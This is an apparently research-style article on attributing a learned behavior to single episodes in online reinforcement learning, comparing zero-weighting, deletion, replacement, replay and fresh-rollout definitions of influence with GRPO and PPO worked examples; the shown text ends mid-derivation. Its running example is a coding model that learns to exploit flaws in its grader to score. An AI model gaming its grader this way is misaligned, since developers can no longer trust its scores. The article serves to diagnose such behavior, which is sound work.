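# What It Means for One Episode to Have Shaped a Policy That Generates Its Own Training Data

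## What is an episode's influence, and what does it mean to remove one?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers have long used it for games and robot control, and developers of large language models now use it to shape how their models reason, write code and treat users. In *online* reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data, so what it has learned so far affects what it does next, which in turn affects what it learns from.

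Data attribution is the study of which pieces of training data gave a model a particular behavior. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, explains that it is useful in reinforcement learning because a language model can learn behaviors nobody asked for, and we would want to know which attempts taught them. Suppose a model that writes code has come to exploit flaws in the programs that grade it. One attempt during training was the first to exploit a flaw and score. Whether the finished model would still cheat without that attempt depends on which of several reasonable meanings we give to "without".

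### Policies, episodes and training rounds

The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or answer. An *episode* (also called a rollout or trajectory) is one complete attempt at a task, together with its score, called the *reward*. For a language model, an episode is typically a prompt, the full answer, and a number such as 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as exploiting flaws in grading.

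*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a series of rounds. In each *training round*, the current policy collects a batch of episodes, and the algorithm then updates the policy on that batch. The *log* of a run records all its episodes in order, with their rewards.

The algorithms that matter here are policy-gradient methods. Leaving out refinements, one update looks like this:

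$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, η for the learning rate, and τ₁ to τ_N for the episodes in the batch. The gradient of log π(τᵢ) is the direction to move the parameters to make episode i more probable. The *advantage* Aᵢ measures how much better the episode did than some baseline. The update makes the episode more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this product of advantage and gradient, taken action by action, as one of the most common estimators in the field.

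Two algorithms come up repeatedly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes several passes over each batch using an objective that stops improving once an action's probability has shifted past a set limit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the policy answer the same prompt several times. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

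### The two routes by which an episode acts

In ordinary supervised learning the data sit in a fixed file. Take out example 500 and example 501 is still what it was. Online reinforcement learning has no such file. Write D_t for the episodes of round t and U for the update rule, and the run is a loop:

$$D_t \sim P(\cdot \mid \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, D_t)$$

The current parameters determine the probabilities of the episodes in the next batch, and that batch determines the next parameters. An episode in round 3 therefore affects the final policy in two ways. In the *update route*, the episode changes the parameters, and the change carries forward through every later update because each update starts from the parameters the last one produced. In the *data route*, the changed parameters make the policy behave differently in round 4, so it collects different episodes to learn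 from. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls these the optimization effect and the sampling effect, and stresses that they are generally entangled because different data lead to different updates, which lead to different data.

In the coding model, much of an episode's influence can come through the data route. Suppose the policy exploits the grader with probability 0.01 per attempt and answers each prompt four times. About 3.9 percent of its groups then contain at least one exploit. If one rewarded exploit raises the probability to 0.02, the share rises to about 7.8 percent, which gives the policy roughly twice as many chances to learn the same exploit again. Removing the first exploit may therefore prevent many of the later ones, but we can't tell from the log which ones.

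Hu and colleagues identify this dependence of data on the model as the problem existing attribution methods could not handle. Methods that ignore it still produce scores, but the scores can diverge from the intended effect, and the errors may compound from round to round. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring influence only within a single round, where the batch is already fixed.

### Influence is a comparison

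*Influence* is the difference between two models. One is the model that training produced. The other is the model that an altered run, without the episode, would have produced. If B is a number that measures the behavior of interest, the influence of an episode is

$$I = B(\theta^{\text{with}}) - B(\theta^{\text{without}})$$

The log of one run supplies only the first term, and searching it for episodes that display the behavior is a poor substitute for the second. In GRPO, an episode can clearly display a behavior without changing the policy. If all four answers to a prompt exploit the grader and score 1, each score equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the group leaves the policy unchanged. *Selective Rollout* (2026) says this holds for any group whose rewards are all equal. An objective that also penalizes drift from a reference model, like the one in *DeepSeekMath*,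 can still move the policy a little. An exploit that failed while the other answers in its group succeeded would have trained the policy to avoid exploiting.

Rerunning a large training run once per episode would take too much compute, so researchers approximate an episode's influence. The quantity they want to know is the *estimand*, and the procedure they use to approximate it is the *estimator*. Hu and colleagues, for instance, use an estimator that multiplies the gradient of the training objective on one record by the gradient of a target behavior. A large positive product suggests that learning from the record moved the policy toward the behavior. An estimator can be accurate or inaccurate only relative to some estimand, so two estimators that disagree may both be accurate about different quantities.

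Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that "the influence of this example" has no definite meaning until one specifies the behavior to be measured, the intervention on the example, and the training process that turns the intervention into an altered model. To test whether these choices matter even without approximation error, they used a logistic regression trained on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, to classify them. Its objective has a single optimum, so they could compute altered models to high precision. They ranked 1,000 training images by influence on each test image, changed one component of the specification at a time, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

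| What changed | Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Loss against margin over the best rival label | 0.747 | 87% |
| Behavior | Loss against raw score of the label | 0.408 | 70% |
| Intervention | Removal against a very small extra weight | 0.980 | 99% |
| Intervention | Removal against a large extra weight | 0.771 | 89% |
| Training process | One gradient step against five | 0.957 | 98% |
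| Training process | One gradient step against re-optimization | 0.043 | 52% |

The behavior rows are perhaps the most surprising, because loss, margin and raw score all seem to measure the model's confidence in a prediction. They give different results because a training image can raise the right label's score but raise a rival label's score by more, which makes the image helpful by raw score and harmful by loss. In the last row, the two rankings agree on little more than half of all pairs, about what chance would give. That comparison is slightly less clean than the others because the re-optimization ranking comes from a formula for infinitesimal changes, with a small stabilizing term, rather than from an actual second optimization.

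The same dependence appears in language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned, and used one estimator, TracIn, to find the poisoned ones. TracIn reached an average precision of 0.87 when the behavior was the model's score for the wrong target answer. When the behavior was the loss on the explanation preceding the answer, average precision fell to 0.10, about the same as random picking.

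These disagreements arise even when the training data is fixed, as with the clothing classifier, which has no data route. In online learning, one must also decide where the episodes after the removal come from. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) therefore treats what happens to later data as a separate choice, alongside the unit one perturbs and the quantity one evaluates. The main options for later data give the *replay effect* (the altered learner trains on the later episodes exactly as recorded), the *fresh-rollout effect* (it collects its own) and the *seed-averaged effect* (the influence is averaged over random draws).

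When the question is about a disposition, the behavior must be defined equally carefully, because a single answer is not enough to measure it. Nautiyal planted a habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, and measured it as the share of 20 held-out prompts on which the model gave the planted reply. Here, B stands for a measure of this kind.

### Three ways to remove an episode

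That leaves the intervention. "Remove the episode" sounds unambiguous, but the episode has siblings, and their treatment depends on it.

The least disruptive option is to give the episode's update *zero weight*. Each advantage in the update formula is multiplied by a factor wᵢ, which is 1 for every episode in the actual run and becomes 0 for the removed episode. The removed episode stays in the history, and the other episodes keep the advantages they had. Rege defines the intervention this way, with the learner observing the interaction but not updating from it.

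One can instead *delete* the episode before the algorithm computes advantages, as if the batch had been one episode smaller. Or one can *replace* it by having the same policy answer the same prompt again and training on the new answer.

A GRPO group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 shows how different these are. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the success has advantage 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when rewards take only two values, the advantage of a success is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, here √3. These figures assume that the standard deviation divides by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). *OR Else* (2026) points out that conventions differ, and dividing by one less than the group size would give +1.5 and −0.5, which follow the same pattern.

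Giving the success zero weight removes its push of +1.73 but leaves the three failures' pushes of −0.58 each. Advantages within a group always sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, but the three that remain do not. The failures have negative advantages only because the success raised the mean, so one effect of the removed episode is still present. If the success is instead deleted before the advantages are computed, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, every advantage is zero, and the group produces no update.

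Suppose a policy can give two answers to the prompt, a rewarded one with probability 0.25 and an unrewarded one, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the rewarded answer. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.75 for the rewarded answer and −0.25 for the other. The success contributes 1.73 × 0.75 ≈ 1.30 to the sum, and the three failures contribute 3 × (−0.58) × (−0.25) ≈ 0.43. Dividing the sum by the four episodes and applying a learning rate of 1 raises the log-odds by 0.43, which raises the probability of the rewarded answer from 0.25 to 0.34.

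| Treatment of the success | Advantage of the first answer | Advantage of each failure | Probability of the rewarded answer afterwards | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.34 | |
| Zero weight | (+1.73, not used) | −0.58 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Deleted before advantages | none | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Replaced, new answer fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Replaced, new answer succeeds | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.34 | 0 |

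When the episode is given zero weight, the rewarded answer still becomes slightly more likely, because lowering the probability of the only alternative raises its own. A language model has countless alternatives, most of them also wrong, so the probability taken from three failed answers may not go to a correct one. When the episode is replaced, its influence depends on the new attempt. The policy succeeds again one time in four, which makes the influence zero. Otherwise the influence is 0.09, so the average is about 0.07. This average is close to the zero-weight figure only by coincidence.

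Deleting an episode can also strengthen the training signal from those that remain. In a group with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, each success has advantage +1. If one success is deleted, the other's advantage rises to +1.41 because success is now rarer in the group. The policy therefore learns from the remaining success part of what it would have learned from the deleted one. Deletion also has a smaller side effect. Because the loss is averaged over the batch, deleting one of N episodes scales up the contributions of all the others by N/(N−1), including answers to unrelated prompts.

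Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, give this coupling as a reason to prefer PPO for attribution. They observe that removing one answer from a GRPO group shifts the baseline for the whole group, which changes the gradients of all the other answers. PPO takes its baseline from the critic, a separate model that estimates how well an attempt should go. The separation is imperfect, because implementations commonly normalize advantages across the batch and train the policy and critic together. Shu and colleagues handle this by treating the advantages as fixed numbers when they score an episode, which amounts to scoring it under zero weight.

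The choice of intervention can make a large difference over a whole training stage. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) make a rare exact comparison, though with a different algorithm and on single steps of episodes. They trained a simulated driving agent by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every combination of situation and action, and then recomputed the table from the same log in two ways. One omitted all updates from bad experiences, such as leaving the road. The other kept those updates but removed their penalties. On a loop route, the original agent reached its goal from all 40 test starts, the agent without the updates from 27, and the agent without the penalties from 9. On a route with a pedestrian, the figures were 34, 32 and 10. Removing only the penalties did more damage than removing the updates, presumably because the agent still learned from the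 dangerous actions but without the penalties that discouraged them.

One of their cases concerns a single step in training episode 435, where the agent drove straight on with the throttle open and left the road. In the same situation, the finished agent brakes and steers left, which it prefers by a margin of 6.14 in estimated value. Without the update from that step, it prefers to drive straight, by 1.49. With the update but without its penalty, it still steers left, by 0.48. So that experience made the difference to the decision under the first intervention but not under the second, with the log and everything else held equal. These results come from one agent and one training run per stage, but the recomputation is exact, so approximation error cannot explain the contrast.

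The interventions suit different questions. Setting the episode's weight to zero isolates what the policy learned directly from it. Deleting the episode also removes its effect on its siblings, but results in a group size that the real run never used. Replacing it comes closest to showing what would have happened if the policy had, by chance, answered differently that time, but adds a new random draw to the comparison.

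### One episode, several uses

An episode often enters more than one update. PPO makes several passes over each batch, and the pseudocode in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reshuffles the batch into new minibatches before every pass. Shu and colleagues collect 512 episodes per round and go through them twice in minibatches of 64, so each round has up to sixteen updates and each episode takes part in two of them. GRPO also allows an episode to enter several updates, although the training run in *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch.

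Attribution methods differ in how they treat repeated uses of the same sample. Liu and colleagues measure the influence of one sample in one minibatch, so removing it leaves any other use of that sample in place. Hu and colleagues add up a sample's scores over all the minibatches that contain it. In both works, a sample is often one step of an episode (a situation and the action taken in it) rather than the whole episode. Adding up single uses only approximates the episode's influence, because the second use starts from parameters that the first has already changed. If the first use changed the policy enough, PPO's limit may also reduce the second use's gradient to zero.

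From here on, removing an episode means giving all its steps zero weight in every update that uses them, including updates to the critic in PPO. Deletion and replacement will always be called by those names. Zero weighting leaves everything up to and including the episode unchanged, so the real and altered runs are identical until the first update that uses it. But it leaves in place the episode's effect on its siblings' advantages, as in the group of four.

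A positive influence means that the episode strengthened the measured behavior, and a negative one that it weakened it. Several of the works above subtract in the other order, taking the altered model's result minus the actual model's. Li and colleagues do this, so under removal their negative scores mark examples that support the behavior. Rege does the same for the effect of a finite change in weight, but Rege's derivative with respect to the weight has the sign used here. Liu and colleagues also take altered minus actual, but they apply it to the negative of the return, so their scores have the sign used here and negative ones mark samples that lowered the return.

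## What does replaying the recorded rollouts without the episode measure?

The replay effect leaves the update route open and closes the data route, because every later batch stays exactly as the log recorded it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Restore the checkpoint from just before the first update that used the episode, including the optimizer's internal state and, in PPO, the critic.
2. Set the episode's weight to zero in every update that uses it.
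3. Run all later updates on the logged episodes, in the logged order and with the same minibatches.
4. Measure the behavior in the resulting model and subtract it from the same measurement in the original model.

Rege writes this as a recursion. In the notation of the training loop, with w_t for the weights of the episodes in round t, it becomes

$$\theta'_1 = \theta_1, \qquad \theta'_{t+1} = U(\theta'_t, D_t, w_t)$$

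All weights are 1 except the removed episode's, which is 0. The altered parameters θ′ carry a prime but the batches D_t do not, because they are the batches the original policy collected. If training ends after round T, the replay effect is

$$I_{\text{replay}} = B(\theta_{T+1}) - B(\theta'_{T+1})$$

Replay needs no new interaction with a simulator, a robot or a grader. This matters most for language models, which write one token at a time. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, note that this makes generating answers particularly compute-intensive. In small control tasks, replay saves little time. For example, when Liu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, collecting a round of data took 1.5 seconds and training on it took 17.7.

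Replay also gives a single, repeatable number. The recursion involves no random draws, so two people who replay the same log with the same numerics and data order should get the same number.

### From fixed datasets to recorded rollouts

The idea comes from supervised learning. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) uses it to find harmful training examples. The paper defines an example's influence using a hypothetical second training run that starts from the same parameters and takes the same minibatches in the same order, but without that example. Any minibatch that contained the example loses the example's gradient but keeps its original divisor, so this is zero weighting in the sense used here.

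*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which measures the effect of removing an example from the particular iteration that used it. The same example can therefore have a different influence early in training than late. The paper estimates this influence for Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 1 percent of a large text collection. Average influence on the final model was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose toward the end.

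Both groups approximate this influence instead of rerunning the training for every example. Removing an example leaves a small difference Δ in the parameters, and each later update transforms it:

$$\Delta_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\Delta_k$$

Here I is the identity matrix and H_k is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch k. The update shrinks the difference where the loss curves upward and enlarges it where the loss curves downward.

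Holding later data constant loses nothing when the dataset is fixed, but reinforcement learning researchers have often done the same with data that the agent itself collected. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that store their experiences in a buffer and train on them repeatedly. Its leave-one-out method removes one experience from the finished buffer and retrains the agent on the rest. The rest of the buffer stays the same, although an agent trained without that experience might have collected different data. Unlike the recursion above, this method also makes the whole buffer available from the first update, so the original order of the experiences is lost.

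Their time estimate shows why exact removal is rare. The buffer grows by one experience per iteration, so testing every experience in a run of I iterations takes about I² iterations. They estimated that this would take about 462 days for a simulated humanoid, while their faster method took about one day. The faster method assigns each experience a random mask that switches off some of the network's parameters whenever the agent learns from that experience. Reversing the mask then gives a version of the network that has learned little from that experience.

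*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper by some of the researchers behind RL-IF, applies replay to agents that train on fresh batches. It defines a replay-based leave-one-out objective, replay-LOO, which holds the later rollout buffers fixed to isolate the update route. The paper reports that its influence estimates correlate strongly with the effects of actual leave-one-out retraining.

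In the appendix to *RL-IF*, Liu and colleagues tested how far ahead such estimates remain accurate. They held the rollouts fixed, retrained without individual samples, and compared the true effects with estimates from two methods over horizons of one to five rounds. Their own method, which carries the parameter difference through every later update as in the formula above, produced estimates that correlated highly with these effects, and the correlation declined only slowly as the horizon grew. TracIn, which multiplies two gradients and ignores how later updates change that difference, did well at one round but failed to capture effects over longer horizons.

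For example, suppose each round has 16 updates, and each update shrinks a difference in one direction by 1 percent and enlarges a difference in another by 1 percent. After one round, the two differences are 0.85 and 1.17 times their original size, so an estimator that treats both as unchanged is fairly close. After five rounds, they are 0.45 and 2.2 times their original size, and two episodes with the same TracIn score can have effects that differ by a factor of five.

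These results validate estimators of the replay effect, but they don't show how close that effect comes to the result of collecting new data, because the test kept the rollouts fixed.

### Which probabilities should the replay use?

The main problem with replay is that the altered learner trains on episodes it might never have produced. In the coding model, one rewarded exploit doubled the probability of exploiting the grader from 1 to 2 percent, and the policy with the higher rate generated the next round's log. The altered learner never trained on that exploit, so its rate is still 1 percent. Replaying the log therefore trains it on about twice as many exploits as it would have produced.

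This problem is easy to see in PPO because its objective divides the current probability of an action by its probability under an "old" policy. In an ordinary run, the old policy is both the one that collected the batch and the one from which the round's updates start. In a replay, these are different policies. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) point out in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* that the old policy serves two purposes. The first is importance sampling, which corrects for the difference between the policy being trained and the policy that generated the data, so the old policy must be the one that collected the data. The second is to limit how far the policy moves in one round, which can be done with any recent policy.

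The table shows how the altered learner would respond to logged exploits under three choices, assuming that PPO's limit is 20 percent and that an exploit is a single action.

| Old policy used in the replay | Initial push from a rewarded exploit | Probability at which that push stops | Initial push from a failed exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded policy for both jobs | Half | 0.024 | None |
| Altered learner for both jobs | Full | 0.012 | Full |
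| Recorded policy for the correction, altered learner for the limit | Half | 0.012 | Half |

Under the first choice, the ratio starts at 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, which is already below PPO's lower limit of 0.8, so failed exploits have no effect on the learner. Rewarded ones can more than double its probability of exploiting in a single round. The second choice restores the limit but doesn't correct for the surplus of exploits in the log. The third keeps the restored limit and also halves the update from each exploit, which on average offsets their doubled frequency.

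Hilton and colleagues tested all three on 16 video games by training PPO on data from several rounds earlier. Even slightly old data hurt performance with either single choice, but when the two jobs were separated, performance held up well until the data were about eight rounds old.

The RINSE method of Liu and colleagues uses the same separation. RINSE trains for up to five rounds, estimates which samples did harm, discards the worst of them (10 percent in most tasks), returns to the starting checkpoint and replays the rest. It uses a version of PPO that replaces the hard limit with a penalty on the distance between policies (the KL divergence), and changes the objective for the replay to

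$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(a \mid s)}\,\hat{A} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta'_t}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

The ratio still divides by the probability under θ_t, the policy that collected the data in state s. The penalty, with strength β, now measures the distance from θ′_t, the retrained policy at the start of the round. Ordinary training uses θ_t for both. If the replay removes nothing, θ′_t equals θ_t and the objective is the same as the original, so the comparison with the real run remains valid.

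Across six control tasks, RINSE needed on average 42.8 percent fewer rollouts than standard PPO to reach the same performance. Replays of a few rounds can therefore produce good policies even when they omit a tenth of the data. In the two tasks where Liu and colleagues varied the number of rounds replayed, the benefit leveled off at about five. They warn that very long replays create a severe mismatch between the recorded data and the policy learning from it.

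Methods that reuse old answers to train language models face the same choice and make it differently. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) uses the recorded probability only in the clipped ratio. This leaves the gradient biased, but the method limits the effect by discarding old answers and mixing in fresh ones. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) stores and reuses both the advantages and the probabilities. In GRPO, a replay would compute the same advantages as those stored, because they depend only on the logged rewards. In PPO, they also depend on the critic, which changes when the episode is removed, so a replay must either keep the recorded advantages or recompute them.

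The estimand depends on how the replay is computed. In Rege's bandit example, a learner chooses repeatedly between two options and divides each reward by its own current probability of the chosen option. A replay there uses the altered learner's probability even for choices the original learner made. Another replay of the same log could use the recorded probabilities and give a different influence. A report of a replay effect should therefore state which probabilities and advantages were used.

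### What happens to learners that train on another agent's data?

Experiments that predate the current work on attribution show how badly such training can go. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained game-playing agents in pairs. The active agent played and learned as usual, while the passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order but played only during testing. The agents otherwise differed only in their random initial weights. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were enough for its partner. On average, the two preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of situations.

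A second version, the forked experiment, comes closer to a replay because both agents start with identical weights. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent for part of its budget, copied it, and froze the original. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy's performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games, even though the data came from a policy that was initially identical to its own. When they instead froze the buffer of recent experience and kept training the agent on it, performance collapsed in a similar way but more slowly.

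Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the gap between active and passive agents to data with too few examples of the actions a good policy avoids. These agents estimate the value of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. If the network overestimates a rare action, an active agent tries it, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate, but a passive agent never gets that result. The researchers also tested whether errors grow because the agents learn from their own value estimates, but giving the passive agent the active agent's estimates as targets closed only a small part of the gap.

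Making 10 to 20 percent of the data self-generated substantially reduced the passive agent's underperformance, and an even mixture eliminated it. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) later also found that passive agents tended to underperform. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) is less encouraging about small amounts of self-generated data, because its passive agent generated 10 percent of the shared data and still did significantly worse than its partner.

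It is uncertain how much of this applies to a replay. Ostrovski's agents learn the values of actions, while policy-gradient methods adjust probabilities directly. More importantly, the passive agents either started from different weights or made updates that the active agent never made. In a replay, the altered learner starts as an exact copy and repeats the original updates, apart from one episode's contribution. If nothing were removed and the arithmetic were exact, it would end as the same model. The risk therefore depends on how fast the small difference caused by removing the episode grows.

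The most direct evidence, from Sheng and colleagues, is discouraging. They saved every batch from an online run that trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math problems with MaxRL, a policy-gradient method that gives a prompt more weight the less often the model solves it. They then replayed the original updates from the same starting model, with the same rewards and settings and no data removed. In the replay, accuracy on a math test first improved, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. Importance sampling with the recorded token probabilities kept the replay close to the original until about step 600 of 1,000, when accuracy dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

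They trace the instability to the baseline that the update subtracts from each reward, here the average success rate. Subtracting it doesn't change the expected update when a model trains on its own answers, but when another policy wrote the answers, it shifts the expected update away from that policy. Small numerical discrepancies are enough to start a gap between the two policies, and later updates can widen it. In a second experiment, with a smaller model, the measured distance grew by several orders of magnitude as performance collapsed.

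This is a serious problem for attribution. Removing an episode probably creates a larger initial difference than rounding does, so a replay over hundreds of updates could collapse no matter which episode is removed. The subtraction would then assign a large influence to almost any episode. A sensible check is to replay the complete log first. If that doesn't reproduce the original model, the gap between the original and a replay without the episode can't be attributed to the episode.

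Sheng and colleagues found a stable alternative they call maximum likelihood replay. It trains the model to imitate all the recorded answers, right or wrong, and ignores the rewards. With one update per batch, it stayed within about 1 percentage point of the original run on average across four benchmarks. But it is a poor way to measure an episode's influence, because it changes what the model learns from the episode. In the original run, a failed exploit taught the model to avoid exploiting, whereas imitating that exploit would teach the model to exploit.

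### Does replay keep too much?

The objection to replay is that it keeps later episodes that the removed one led to. Suppose the coding model's log contains one exploit in round 3 and several hundred in later rounds. A replay without the first exploit still trains the learner on all the others, so it probably learns to exploit the grader anyway. The replay effect of the first exploit is then close to zero, even if the policy would never have found the others without it.

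Research on fixed datasets suggests that this will happen often. Wang and colleagues show that an early example loses influence when many similar examples follow it, because the later ones can teach the same thing. In their example, a text about quantum computing matters more to the final model if few other texts on the subject come after it. In a fixed dataset, those later texts would be there whether or not the model had trained on the first one. In online learning, the more an episode shapes later data, the more episodes the log will contain that can teach the same thing.

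Sheng and colleagues trained the base model by imitation on only the last of 1,000 batches. On a set of logic puzzles, the base model began 71.9 percentage points behind the final model. After training on the last batch it was 0.9 points behind, and after training on the full archive it was 0.3 points behind. The first 999 batches were hardly needed to reproduce the final performance, although the original run had needed them to reach a policy that could generate the last batch. A smaller model, on a set of math problems, needed the last 50 batches to recover most of its performance. Because these replays used imitation, they do not show that early episodes would be equally dispensable under the original updates.

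Replay is still the right method when the question is about the log itself. A developer may want to train another model on the log, which Sheng and colleagues show can work, and need to know which episodes would pass on the habit of exploiting the grader. Deleting the first exploit leaves the later ones in the log, so a replay effect near zero correctly indicates that the deletion would not help. The same reasoning applies to RINSE, which leaves samples out of batches that have already been collected. But a developer who wants to know why the log filled up with exploits cannot hold the later episodes fixed, and has to let a learner trained without the first exploit collect its own.

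## What does retraining with fresh rollouts measure?

The fresh-rollout effect leaves both routes open. The altered learner carries the missing update forward, as it does in a replay, but from the next round on it also collects its own episodes. To measure the effect:

1. Restore the checkpoint from just before the first update that used the episode.
2. Finish that round on the recorded batch, with the episode's weight at zero.
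3. In every later round, let the altered learner collect new episodes, score them with the original grader, and train on them.
4. Measure the behavior in the final model and subtract the result from the same measurement in the original model.

The recorded batch stays in step 2 because the policy had already collected it before the first update.

In the coding model, the altered learner enters round 4 with a 1 percent chance of exploiting the grader instead of 2 percent. It may discover the flaw a few rounds later and end up exploiting it just as often, or it may never discover it.

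Besides the log, the rerun needs the optimizer's state and, in PPO, the critic, just as a replay does. It also needs the prompts or simulator, any tools the model used, and the version of the grader that scored the original answers. If engineers changed the grader during the original run, the rerun needs the same change at the same point, or the comparison will include the effect of the grader change.

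Retraining with fresh rollouts also takes compute for the rest of the run. Suppose a run has 100 rounds of 512 episodes. Testing the removal of one episode means repeating half the run on average, so testing all 51,200 once would take about as much compute as 25,600 full runs. Liu and colleagues used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of removing single samples in FrozenLake, a small navigation task, over only two rounds. In two simulated walking tasks, they removed random sets of 4,096 samples instead, because removing a single sample often changes the final policy less than random variation between runs does. Each task took 3,200 reruns per seed, with 32 reruns for each of 100 sets, and they used three seeds.

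### The expected effect, given the history

Two reruns from the same checkpoint will usually give different results because the policy samples its answers at random. The result of a single rerun therefore reflects both the episode's effect and chance in later sampling. Rege instead defines the influence as a difference between two averages.

Write h for the history up to the episode, c for one possible sequence of all later episodes, and w for the episode's weight, which is 1 in the real run and 0 after removal. Let Q_w(c | h) be the probability that the learner goes on to collect c, and B_w(h, c) the behavior of the final model if it does. The expected behavior is

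$$\Psi_w(h) = \sum_c Q_w(c \mid h)\, B_w(h, c)$$

and the expected fresh-rollout effect is

$$I_{\text{fresh}}(h) = \Psi_1(h) - \Psi_0(h)$$

The weight appears twice on the right of the first formula. It changes B through the update route and Q through the data route.

Rege's model collects one interaction per round. The simplest way to extend it to batches is to count the episode's whole batch as part of the history. Zero weighting leaves that history unchanged, so h is equally probable with and without the removal, and both averages start from the same situation.

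One could hold more of the run constant, or less. If we condition on the whole log, there is only one possible c, the learner has nothing left to collect, and the result is the replay effect. If we condition only on what happened before the episode, we no longer know which episode we are removing. In the coding model, we would be asking about whatever answer the policy happened to give at that point in round 3, which is an exploit only 1 percent of the time. If an exploit there has an influence of 0.2 and any other answer has none, the average is 0.002. That figure describes a position in the run, and Rege accordingly calls it a slot-level influence. Conditioning on the history up to and including the episode keeps the exploit in view and leaves everything after it free to change. (Whether one should average over later draws at all, or over those of the whole run, is a separate choice.)

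### How much of the effect comes through each route?

Each term in the sum for Ψ is a product, so the product rule shows what happens when the weight changes slightly:

$$\left.\frac{d\Psi_w}{dw}\right|_{w=1} = \sum_c Q_1(c \mid h)\,\frac{dB_w(h,c)}{dw} \;+\; \sum_c \frac{dQ_w(c \mid h)}{dw}\,B_1(h,c)$$

The first sum is the *expected replay effect*. It takes every log that the original learner could have gone on to collect, replays it with a slightly different weight on the episode, and averages the results according to each log's probability. The replay effect defined earlier uses only the log that the run produced. The second sum is the *data-shift term*, which Rege calls the future-law correction. It holds the final behavior for each log fixed and changes only the logs' probabilities.

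Removing an episode is not a slight change, but a similar split holds exactly for the whole step from 1 to 0:

$$\Psi_1 - \Psi_0 = \sum_c Q_1\,(B_1 - B_0) \;+\; \sum_c (Q_1 - Q_0)\,B_0$$

Suppose the coding model's run can continue in only two ways after the first exploit, with many later exploits or with few. The table gives invented probabilities for each continuation, along with the final model's rate of exploiting the grader.

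| Later episodes | Probability, first exploit kept | Probability, first exploit removed | Final rate, kept | Final rate, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many exploits | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Few exploits | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With the first exploit, the expected final rate is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.34. Without it, the expected rate is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12. The expected fresh-rollout effect is therefore 0.22. The expected replay effect is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, and the shift in data contributes the other 0.14. A developer who replayed the recorded log would measure an effect of either 0.10 or 0.05, depending on which kind of log the run produced.

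Rege also writes the data-shift term in a second way that makes it easier to interpret. Probabilities always sum to 1, so whatever the episode adds to the probability of some logs it takes from others. In the table, it adds 0.4 to one row and takes 0.4 from the other. We can therefore subtract any constant from the final behavior without changing the sum. The constant Rege chooses is the behavior immediately after the update on the episode, B(θ_{t+1}):

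$$\sum_c \frac{dQ_w(c \mid h)}{dw}\,\big[B_1(h,c) - B(\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

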